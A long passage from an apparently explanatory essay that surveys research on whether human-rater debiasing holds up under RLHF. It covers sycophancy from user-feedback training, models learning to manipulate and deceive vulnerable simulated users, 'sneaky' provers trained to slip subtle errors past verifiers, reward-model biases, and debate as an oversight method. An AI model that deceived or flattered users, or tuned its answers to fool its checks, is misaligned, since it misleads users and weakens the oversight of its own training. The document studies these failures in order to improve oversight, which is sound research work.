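In the same paper, the researchers trained a small model against AI judges whose instructions either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the instructions emphasized these values than when they played them down. The researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions. The result still suggests that changing a judge's instructions can affect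 the trained model's behavior, though the judges were not people.

### Training on what users like

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

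Before release, standard evaluations of the update were mostly positive, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' judgment. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

This case involves real people's approval, so it is closer to the worry about raters than any experiment with a simulated judge. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down follow no debiasing protocol and don't have to give a reason, and most are judging an answer about their own lives. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures on how many false statements users accepted, so we can't tell how much damage the clicks alone caused.

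It does give a concrete case in which user approval failed to reveal a bad update. Users reacted positively because the model was pleasing them, so a test meant to catch bad updates favoured this one. The people who noticed something wrong were experienced testers who spent a lot of time with the model. That is mildly encouraging for careful rating, though their doubts were vague and the company overruled them.

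Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already studied a more extreme version with simulated users. Models trained on these users' feedback reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that reinforcement learning can find such weaknesses where they exist, but not how common they are among real people.

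This behaviour would barely show in an average over users. A debiasing protocol that worked on 98% of people could look nearly perfect while training taught the model to exploit the other 2%. The danger is probably smaller with paid raters, because the model has to be able to tell who is vulnerable. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, but the question about the captain contains no clue about who will rate the answer. Carroll is also one of the critics of the story experiments. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how strong that incentive is when the feedback comes from hired raters.

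A popular answer can mislead without fabricating anything. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from evaluators, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Paltering, or misleading someone with literally true statements, rose by 4.1%. A genuine quotation used out of context is one example. These figures count misleading language in the answers, so they don't show how many people it would have misled, with or without a protocol.

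### Training aimed at changing people's choices

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 on political conversations between 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people. They had trained some of the models directly to persuade, in part with a reward model that predicted from earlier conversations which reply would be most persuasive. This training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing the models raised it by up to 27%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' factual claims less accurate.

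The training again optimized against a stand-in, but this one was built from people's measured changes of opinion, and the effect carried over to new people. The participants were not raters and had no debiasing protocol. They were chatting about a policy rather than trying to catch errors, and they earned nothing extra for finding one, so the size of the effect may not apply to people whose job is to check. The more relevant finding is that accuracy fell even though the training aimed at persuasion and didn't ask for false claims.

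In a 2020 experiment that involved no language, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained a neural network on people's choices in simple games to predict their next choice. They then trained an adversary against this network and tried it on new participants. In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options, and the adversary decided in advance which choices would be rewarded. It had to give both options the same number of rewards over the whole game, so neither was better. By timing the rewards, it still got people to choose the option it was targeting about 70% of the time. It did this partly by assigning the other option's rewards to turns when the person was unlikely to choose that option.

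The participants had no debiasing protocol and no reason to suspect an opponent. A protocol that changed how people chose would have made the network a worse model of them. The adversary would then have been less effective until the researchers collected choices from people using the protocol, refit the network and retrained the adversary. Companies do this with their raters in every routine round of RLHF.

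## What happened when a check was improved and the model was trained again

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model against a check, improved the check using what the model had learned to write, and trained the model again. A company that kept debiasing its raters would go through a similar loop. In this study, though, the check was a small language model instead of a person, and the task was grade-school maths, where every problem has a known answer.

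The OpenAI researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds per solution had judged the original model's work reliably. They were slower and less accurate on the new solutions, even though the training had not rewarded the model for confusing them.

### One round of the game

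The researchers used two models from the GPT-4 family. The larger one, the prover, writes step-by-step solutions. The smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. Each round has three steps.

1. The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. It learns to score the right one higher, by the same rule that developers use for reward models.
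2. The prover learns to convince this verifier. A prompt assigns it one of two roles for each problem. In the "helpful" role it earns most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The researchers add solutions from both roles to the verifier's training data, with labels saying which are wrong, and start the next round.

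Both models start each round from their original state, and only the verifier's training data changes. If a later verifier is harder to fool, the new examples must be the reason. The two models also train on different problems, so the verifier can't memorize the answers to the problems the prover works on.

Ideally, the verifier would accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject every wrong solution that any similar prover could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that this ideal corresponds to an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its scores first and the prover then responds as well as it can. In strategic classification, the Jury likewise moves first and the Contestant responds. The proof assumes the prover can write any solution, and doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium.

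### Deception took longer to find

In the main run, a round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Reaching that point took more training steps in later rounds. But one network played both roles, so the increase might have come from interference between them. The researchers therefore trained separate sneaky provers against the verifiers from each round, using three different rewards.

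When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, these attacks found an exploit within 8,000 steps only in round 0. Two of the three attacks could still exploit a verifier a tenth that size until round 4. Verifiers from later rounds were also better at best-of-n selection when half of the candidates were right.

This is the best experimental evidence for the durability view, because the attacker trained specifically against the improved check and still failed. But an attack that fails after 8,000 training steps might succeed after 80,000, and Kirchner and colleagues call their set of attacks far from complete.

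The result also depended on the size of the verifier. With a verifier of relative size 10⁻⁴, training became unstable and produced weak, repetitive solutions. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor training settings as the cause in either case, but they suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

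The result also depended on the prover's reward. The successful version gave a fixed penalty to any solution with a below-average score, whether the prover was playing the helpful or the sneaky role. Under an alternative reward, a solution received its score only if it was correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky one. With this reward, the number of steps needed to deceive the verifier fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose only from round 5.

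Kirchner and colleagues think the helpful and sneaky roles had drifted into different styles. A very small model could still easily tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones, but in the last round of the successful version it did little better than chance. When wrong solutions have a distinct style, a verifier can learn to recognize the style without learning to find the error. Raters who study examples of misleading answers could do the same.

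In a variant closer to ordinary RLHF, the prover had no assigned role and its reward was just the verifier's score, which did not specifically favor wrong solutions. The prover eventually over-optimized in each round and its accuracy collapsed, but the collapse generally came later with each successive round. Medium-sized verifiers gained the most. Repeatedly retraining a check on the model's latest mistakes can therefore help it stay reliable for longer, even if nobody trains the model to deceive.

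### The flaws that remained were subtler

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds, though not consistently. In a solution from late in round 0, it added 45 and 90 to get 110, multiplied 3 by 60 to get 150, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. In a round 3 solution about two flatmates buying paint, it added the areas, priced the paint and split the bill correctly. Its only mistake was to divide 1,150 by 400 and get 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates bought four gallons instead of three. But another round 3 solution gave November 11 days.

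GPT-4's grades for small portions of such solutions showed the same trend. The worst portion of each wrong solution stayed bad, so there was still an error to find, but the average portion improved from round to round.

Kirchner and colleagues also gave ten people one minute to judge each sneaky solution. The participants caught a fairly high share of the errors, but that share fell over the rounds. The researchers call this pilot potentially flawed because participants saw the rounds in order over about a month. If participants were getting tired, their accuracy would have fallen even with equally hard solutions throughout. If they were learning, the true decline was steeper than measured.

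The main human study was much better designed. Its 75 participants gave almost 16,000 judgements in random order, with 45 seconds for each solution and no feedback. But the solutions came from the helpful prover, not the sneaky one. People judged solutions from later training rounds faster and more accurately. Solutions from the final round were as easy to check as the original model's, and far more of them were correct, though still fewer than after training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

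None of these people had taken part in the training. Wen and colleagues found that a style that convinced a poor stand-in also convinced people who had more information, but in this study, training against a better stand-in made solutions easier for people to judge. The study measured overall accuracy on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so it doesn't show how many wrong ones people accepted.

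Training in the sneaky role is more adversarial than normal training because it rewards only wrong solutions. The prover can't respond to a stricter verifier by getting the answer right. In a normal run, some of the wrong solutions that became subtler here might have become correct instead.

### Why accountability is a weaker treatment

The verifier improved because it was trained on solutions that had fooled earlier verifiers, each labelled as wrong. Accountability gives a rater no such examples. If she knows that a supervisor may call, she has a reason to read more carefully, but nobody has shown her which earlier paragraphs fooled her, and she may not know that any did. Requiring her to justify her ratings or consider the opposite adds a procedure, but no labelled examples.

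A company could train its raters more like the verifier. After each round of model training, it could show them the new model's answers to questions it had already settled, and tell them which wrong answers they had accepted. This requires questions with trusted answers. Kirchner and colleagues had a trusted answer for every problem, and they expect the method to be less useful for questions where such answers are too hard or expensive to collect. Companies often rely on raters for those questions.

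A follow-up study, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), addresses the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, turn the solution into something a verifier can check. The solver then no longer has to trade accuracy for clarity. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested this division as future work. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers, and the researchers give it the right answer so that it can avoid it. They prove that at equilibrium the translator is faithful to the solver and the verifier accepts only correct solutions. Both the verifier's training and the sneaky translator's task still depend on known answers.

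### Discounting style on a leaderboard

Many developers correct for one cue at a time instead of making the check better at detecting deception in general. The best-known public case is Chatbot Arena, whose operators have published under the names LMSYS, LMArena and Arena. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, contrary to many users' experience.

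The leaderboard uses votes to estimate each model's strength, much as a reward model turns preferences into scores. The correction adds a style term to the equation, so the probability that model A beats model B becomes σ(s_A − s_B + γ·d), where s is a model's strength, d is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much voters respond to that difference. Arena measures style by length in tokens and by the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Because γ accounts for the effect of style on votes, s should more closely reflect the substance of a model's answers. The ranking changed when LMSYS made this correction.

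The correction didn't change what voters saw or how they voted, though. A developer who trains a model on the raw votes has the same incentives as before, and one who aims for a high place in the corrected ranking can still gain from any cue the equation leaves out.

Tone was one such cue. LMArena noticed that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, so in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* it added emoji counts and five levels of sentiment to the equation. It reports a coefficient of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for both headers and a very positive tone. Neutral and negative tones had coefficients below zero, and emojis made almost no difference. Voters still rewarded a positive tone after the correction for length and formatting, but length remained by far the strongest cue.

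When LMArena removed length and formatting from its equation, leaving only tone and emojis, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.042. These cues tend to occur together, so the correction for one partly depends on which others the equation includes.

The evidence doesn't establish that developers turned to cheerfulness because length no longer helped their models' rankings. Arena describes the analysis as observational and notes that a positive tone may go along with better answers. Developers could also have made their models warmer for reasons unrelated to the leaderboard.

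At least one developer tuned a model for the voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena says Meta should have made clear that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then changed its policies and released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. This shows that there is pressure to optimize for votes, but not that the correction for length redirected that pressure toward other features of the answers.

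### Taking biases out of reward models

Reward models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can remove a bias and measure the scores before and after. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models. To test for length bias, they used maths problems with three kinds of answer: a wrong answer of about 170 to 180 words, a correct one of about the same length, and a correct one padded to about 480 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

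An older model favoured correct answers over wrong ones when the correct answers were padded, but did no better than chance when the answers were of ordinary length. Several newer models were trained on data selected to eliminate the preference for long answers. This overcorrected the problem, and these models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues then tried a different correction, which changes a reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers h that it computes for an answer just before scoring it. They averaged h over many padded answers and over many concise ones, then scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get a direction p. The reward model then computed its score from h − (p·h)p, which is h without its component along p.

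The correction brought the scores for padded and concise answers closer together without making the reward models less accurate. It also reduced a bias against hedging. Before the correction, all five models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with a hedge, and adding a hedge to a correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Afterwards, each model preferred the direct wording on questions where it could identify the right answer and the hedged wording where it couldn't.

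The method also worked on a bias towards answers in certain positions. It didn't work well on sycophancy or on a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues think these two biases are too entangled with other features for one direction to capture. These biases may matter most here, since sycophantic agreement is hard to spot without knowing what is true.

All of these tests used fixed answers. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which Fein and Lamparth also worked on, tested corrected reward models in best-of-n selection. The direction-removal method improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models. This is evidence that the correction can withstand some optimization, although selecting answers from an unchanged model puts less pressure on the reward model than training does.

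Another published method, which adjusts scores by fitting a curve to the relation between reward and length, did worse. On a standard set of prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure pools answers to different questions, whereas best-of-n compares answers to the same question. Within each question, the four most advanced reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. The quality of the selected answers fell in two tests and rose in two others, and accuracy on maths problems dropped by 3.6 points for one reward model.

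The clearest case of one cue replacing another is still the training run described earlier, in which a length penalty made a model more confident and less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* suggests why confidence in particular may rise. Hedges add words, so a model penalized for length drops them, and reward models tend to score the remaining text as confident.

The training experiment found no detectable change in sycophancy, though there was a similar reason to expect a rise. The same paper examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong and been judged at fault. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so favouring brevity could also favour flattery, but the correlation alone doesn't show that training will have that effect.

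A correction can also target sycophancy directly. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores answers on a list of named behaviours. The reward model learned from the preferences of a model following Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which discourage sycophancy, but it still rewarded sycophancy. The researchers then required every undesirable behaviour to have a weight of zero or less. With sycophancy penalized, models' feedback on a text depended less on whether the user had said they liked it. This result applies only to the cue the researchers constrained, sycophancy.

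Corrections for a single cue have sometimes held up after retraining, sometimes overshot, and in one clear case pushed the model towards another cue. These results give no reason to expect a model to switch cues every time.

### Workers who face deceptive emails

Phishing training shows how people respond to something like the verifier's labelled examples. Employers send staff emails that imitate attackers' attempts to get people to click a link. Anyone who clicks sees a page explaining that the email was a test and how to recognize the next one.

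Ho, Mirian and colleagues (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight monthly phishing simulations. They randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. This difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the differences between messages, whose click rates ranged from 1.8% to 30.8%. In total, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

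Most earlier laboratory studies found larger benefits, and Ho and colleagues suggest attention is one reason. Volunteers in one such study spent 15 minutes on the training. At the hospital, more than half of the visits to the training page ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the sessions. People who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later than those who started one and didn't finish. The training may have helped them, or people who finish may already be less likely to click.

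Ho and colleagues also describe two trials by Lain and colleagues that are relevant to motive and knowledge. In the larger one, with 14,000 employees over 15 months, people who received training clicked more often than those who didn't. In a later, smaller trial, training helped slightly, but no more than emails that only warned staff of consequences if they failed again. Such a warning resembles accountability. For people who barely looked at the examples, the motive alone seems to have worked about as well as the training.

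Nobody in these trials rewrote the messages to get past trained staff, so the trials have no equivalent of retraining. But the results for individual messages show what simply selecting among them would do. The figures below for trained staff are averages of the four trained groups.

| Subject of the message | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
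| Login problem | 3.44% | 1.13% | 2.31 points |
| Building evacuation | 11.67% | 8.63% | 3.04 points |
| Dress code | 29.96% | 27.07% | 2.89 points |
| Vacation policy | 31.02% | 30.75% | 0.27 points |

An attacker who tried all ten messages and kept the most effective would choose the one about vacation policy against either group, and the benefit of training would be about 0.3 points instead of 1.7. With about 3,600 untrained recipients, that figure has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, so the true benefit for this message could be typical. The dress-code message worked almost as well on untrained staff, and training helped there, so training can work against strong messages. Still, choosing from only ten messages gives the attacker a click rate much larger than any reduction training achieved.

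Other employers have reported better results. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months at an organization with more than 1,300 staff. About 70% of those who fell for one message didn't do so again. The researchers acknowledge that their design reduced confounding but didn't eliminate it. One message can fool 17 times as many people as another, so if the messages late in the year were slightly easier to spot, the fall would look like learning.

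People may also fail to learn the cue that fooled them. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, but Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking on a message and seeing its training page raised the chance of clicking on the next one by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

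The increase was larger when the two messages used similar means of persuasion, though it should have been smaller if staff had learned to recognize the earlier trick. Substituting a new cue may be unnecessary when people still respond to the old one, as these employees often did. Training pages that marked the warning signs in the email made the problem slightly worse, while pages that appealed to emotion or pressed people to report suspicious messages could largely remove it. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking.

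The phishing trials probably understate what a protocol could do on fixed answers. Judging answers is the rater's job, while hospital workers read email to get other work done. The training also reached only those who clicked, a median of 10% of staff per simulation, and most of them closed the page. A protocol built into the rating form would reach every rater on every answer. Still, the trials give little reason to assume that raters will learn from their mistakes as thoroughly as a verifier retrained on thousands of labelled mistakes.

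## Tests of these protocols on people judging AI answers

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers in this field have tested procedures much like the debiasing protocols on people in roughly the rater's position. Most of these tests used answers that had not been optimized to win the participants' approval, so the results are evidence only about how much the procedures help when the answers are fixed. Some experiments on debate did select arguments for persuasiveness.

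### Reading arguments for both answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, report two experiments. In the preliminary one, 192 people each answered four hard two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They made a first guess, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also read an argument by the model for each option before the discussion. This resembles the version of consider-the-opposite that shows people the opposing case instead of asking them to think of it.

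The model alone scored 75%. People who only talked to it scored 69%, so they would have done better by copying its answer every time. People who also read both arguments scored 73%, but the researchers found no reliable overall benefit from the arguments.

In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that, on questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who hadn't. There was no matching loss where the model was right. If accuracy on those other questions didn't change at all, the overall 4-point difference would mean a gain of about 16 points on the quarter of questions the model got wrong. That would be a useful reduction in false positives, but the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. The arguments also made people's confidence less accurate on average, probably because the model is right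 three times out of four, so people who confidently defer to it are usually right.

Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 still answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a model whose wrong answers are consistent. Training had made the wrong answers of Wen and colleagues' model more consistent, so optimization may remove some of the inconsistency that helped participants here.

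### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In the main experiment, people had more time and could check facts online. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they estimated the probability of each option, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching before giving a final estimate. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer, such as what a certain Lojban word means.

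GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. People with the guidance scored 73% and people without it scored 74%. In both groups, confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped people somewhat to tell them apart. People with the guidance gained less confidence in GPT-4's correct answers than people without it, but just as much in its incorrect ones, so the guidance seems to have reduced trust only in the correct answers.

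Participants' notes suggest how this happened. Many searched for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and took that as confirmation. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The students who struggled to list reasons for failing their exam made a similar inference. Training that makes errors harder to find would presumably make such inferences more common.

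The guidance was also mediocre. Experts thought that only 39% of the questions suggested for wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. *RubricBench* (2026) suggests how much the quality of guidance can matter. Two experienced annotators compared pairs of AI answers on 100 items, and were 92% accurate with human-written criteria but only 61% accurate with model-written ones. However, the study had only two annotators and didn't test them without criteria.

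Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment. Perhaps the best judges do worse when they see the model's answer first, but a sample of ten is too small to establish that.

The experiment provides some weak evidence on requiring raters to give reasons. The last 39 participants had to explain in writing how they had reached each final estimate, and earned $15 for each correct answer. Their confidence in wrong answers still rose. Among people without the guidance, accuracy was 74% both before and after this change. But Recchia and colleagues didn't assign the requirement at random, and earlier participants could earn an extra $100 for writing reasons, so many of them probably wrote some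 too. Participants also wrote their reasons after making the judgement, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Recchia and colleagues restrict their conclusions to these simple procedures and to two-option questions. They think confirmation bias could be weaker with expert judges, easier questions or better methods such as multi-turn debate. They also note that nobody had trained GPT-4 to convince evaluators, which would have made the participants' task harder. The guidance produced no gain even on these fixed answers.

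### How deference can look like oversight

Earlier results had been more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard questions with the help of a language model and suggested asking it for the best arguments for or against each option. People working with the model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone, so they seemed to be catching its mistakes.

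Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that people who answered factual exam questions correctly had sent the model fewer messages than people who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, against 5.6). Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages at all. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

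Suppose someone using that strategy knows the answer to 40% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time, both on questions she can answer and on those she can't. She answers from her own knowledge where she can and copies the model elsewhere, so she scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%. That is 12 percentage points better than the model, even though she accepts all its wrong answers to questions she can't answer herself. She would have no advantage over a model that correctly answered every question she can answer.

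The transcripts don't prove that people did this. People may also talk longer about hard questions, and get more of them wrong because they are hard. The explanation also doesn't fit the other half of the 2022 study, where people had five minutes for questions about a long story. They couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the story, and the length of the conversation made no detectable difference, but they still did better than the model alone.

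The rater in the story case is closer to this second group. But a company that tests a protocol on general-knowledge questions could easily mistake what its raters already know for an ability to spot errors.

### Committing to a judgement first

Some procedures make people decide for themselves before they see any AI advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that this can reduce over-reliance, which means following an AI system when it is wrong. Later work by Ma and colleagues found that prompting people to reflect on their own confidence can help. In a 2025 study by He and colleagues, a workflow with several visible steps could reduce blind reliance, but it could also make people distrust correct advice. Jain and colleagues note that much of the wider literature on people working with AI uses stylized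 tasks, such as predicting incomes or reoffending. Those tasks differ greatly from judging answers that a model has learned to make convincing.

A rater could commit in the same way by searching the story and writing down her guess before she sees the paragraph for B. This should help when her search turns up something, but on hard questions she may find little evidence to support her guess. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, everyone guessed before talking to the model, and only 55% of those guesses were right. People then moved strongly towards the model's answer. Because everyone had to guess first, the experiment can't show whether they would have moved further without doing so.

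Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran their own experiments on a real rating task, checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models are accurate. They built an AI assistant that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of its output. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was lowest. The assistant was right about 60% of the time on these sentences, and raters without help were right 69.3% of the time.

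| What raters saw | Assistant was right | Assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% accurate | 61.5% accurate |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% accurate | 64.0% accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% accurate | Significantly worse than with no assistance |

Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict tended to follow them whether they were right or wrong, so overall accuracy didn't reliably improve. Warning raters that the assistant could be wrong didn't prevent this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, had warned that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Showing raters quotations without a verdict raised overall accuracy to 73.3%, apparently because they still had to reach their own conclusion.

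Even this benefit disappeared when Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who had by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and raters did worse when shown the assistant's full output with its confidence than with no help. A protocol's gain can therefore shrink because the raters have changed, even when the model hasn't been retrained. A company that measures the gain after retraining needs a comparison group of equally practised raters. Otherwise it could mistake practice for an effect of the protocol, or blame retraining for a fall that practice caused.

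Jain and colleagues took their sentences from realistic Gemini answers, but nobody had optimized those answers to win the approval of the study's raters. The assistant was also trained to check facts rather than to persuade people.

### Replacing the imagined opponent with a real one

Debate gives a rater a real opponent in place of the one she imagines in consider-the-opposite. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and she chooses between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judges couldn't. Over three rounds, the debaters wrote up to 900 words between them, and software marked each quotation that matched the story word for word.

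For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time and answered questions along the way.

Khan and colleagues optimized the arguments both for debates and for single advisers. For the experiments with people, the model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, standing in for the judge, picked the most persuasive one. Human judges then chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser, and 60% with only the question and the two options. The score after a debate was close to the 89% that people had reached in earlier tests when they could read the stories themselves. Judges did worst when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer.

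Khan and colleagues varied the models' persuasiveness, this time with language models as judges, by using stronger and weaker debaters and selecting from more or fewer candidate arguments. With a single adviser, judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive, because selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. The researchers think this is because RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, so arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve. In debates, more persuasive models made the judges more accurate. Stronger debaters also improved accuracy when the judge was a different model from the one used for selection.

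This is encouraging for the view that these methods keep working under optimization, because the more optimized arguments were the ones that helped. But the optimization involved no training, and the trend was measured only with model judges, since people saw only the best-of-16 arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared a single adviser with two kinds of debate and two kinds of group discussion. Its results are a reason not to assume that people and models respond to debate in the same way. People judged more accurately than models in every format, at least in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

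*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a slightly earlier experiment by Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi, David Rein and others, in which students from New York University's debating team took the place of the models. These debaters were trying to win, but nobody trained them against the judges' verdicts. Judges reached about 84% accuracy, roughly 10 percentage points higher than with a single adviser. The judges had practised for months and learned after each debate whether they were right, yet still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions.

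Bowman also reports early results from a project in which Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained debaters by reinforcement learning. The judge's accuracy rose as the debaters got better at winning. But the judge was a version of Anthropic's Claude 2, and the researchers were training it on correct answers at the same time. Like the improved verifier in Kirchner and colleagues' study, it had help that a rater under a debiasing protocol doesn't get.

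Debate doesn't always help. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In Jain and colleagues' study, one group saw the assistant argue for both verdicts in a single turn. They were as accurate as without help, whichever verdict was right, and they may have ignored the arguments. These raters could look things up, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges depended on the debaters for everything they knew about the story. The rater in the story case is in between, since she has the text but no time to read it.

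The single adviser in these experiments is also an easy baseline to beat, because it is wrong half the time and deferring to it is therefore worthless. A good model is wrong much less often. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a procedure helped human judges do better than they did with a frontier model that simply argued for its own answer.

### Why a real opponent might withstand training

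A rater who imagines an opponent can raise only the objections they think of, and they don't get better at this when the company retrains the model. Training can teach the model to answer the objections raters usually think of, as in the paragraph for B that mentions the crew's grumbling and dismisses it. A real opponent is trained too. If the new paragraph for B deals with the grumbling, the opponent can search all 5,000 words of the story for another sign of mutiny, which the rater can't do.

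The cue model gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose a wrong argument can gain only from tone and apparent thoroughness, while a correct one can also gain from evidence. A single adviser is wrong half the time, and the rater accepts the answer with probability σ(score − 2), as before. In a debate, she picks the correct side with probability σ(correct side's score − wrong side's score). Training puts the same effort into both sides. The rater's accuracy is then as follows:

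| Weights on tone, thoroughness and evidence | Single adviser, 1 unit of effort | Single adviser, 2 units | Debate, 1 unit | Debate, 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 (unaided) | 51% | 50% | 54% | 58% |
| 1, 2, 3 (debiased) | 65% | 54% | 82% | 95% |

More optimization hurts the debiased rater when she hears one side and helps her when she hears both. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with language models as judges. In a debate, both sides can sound confident and thorough, so much of the advantage from those cues cancels out and the verdict depends on the evidence. The unaided rater gains little from debate because she gives evidence little weight. If the model is roughly right, a company would do better to combine debate with a debiasing protocol than to use either alone.

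These results hold only if the two sides argue equally well. If training put twice as much effort into the wrong side as into the correct side, the debiased rater would pick the correct side only 33% of the time. When Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of debates that human judges got wrong, they found that the most common cause was a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations.

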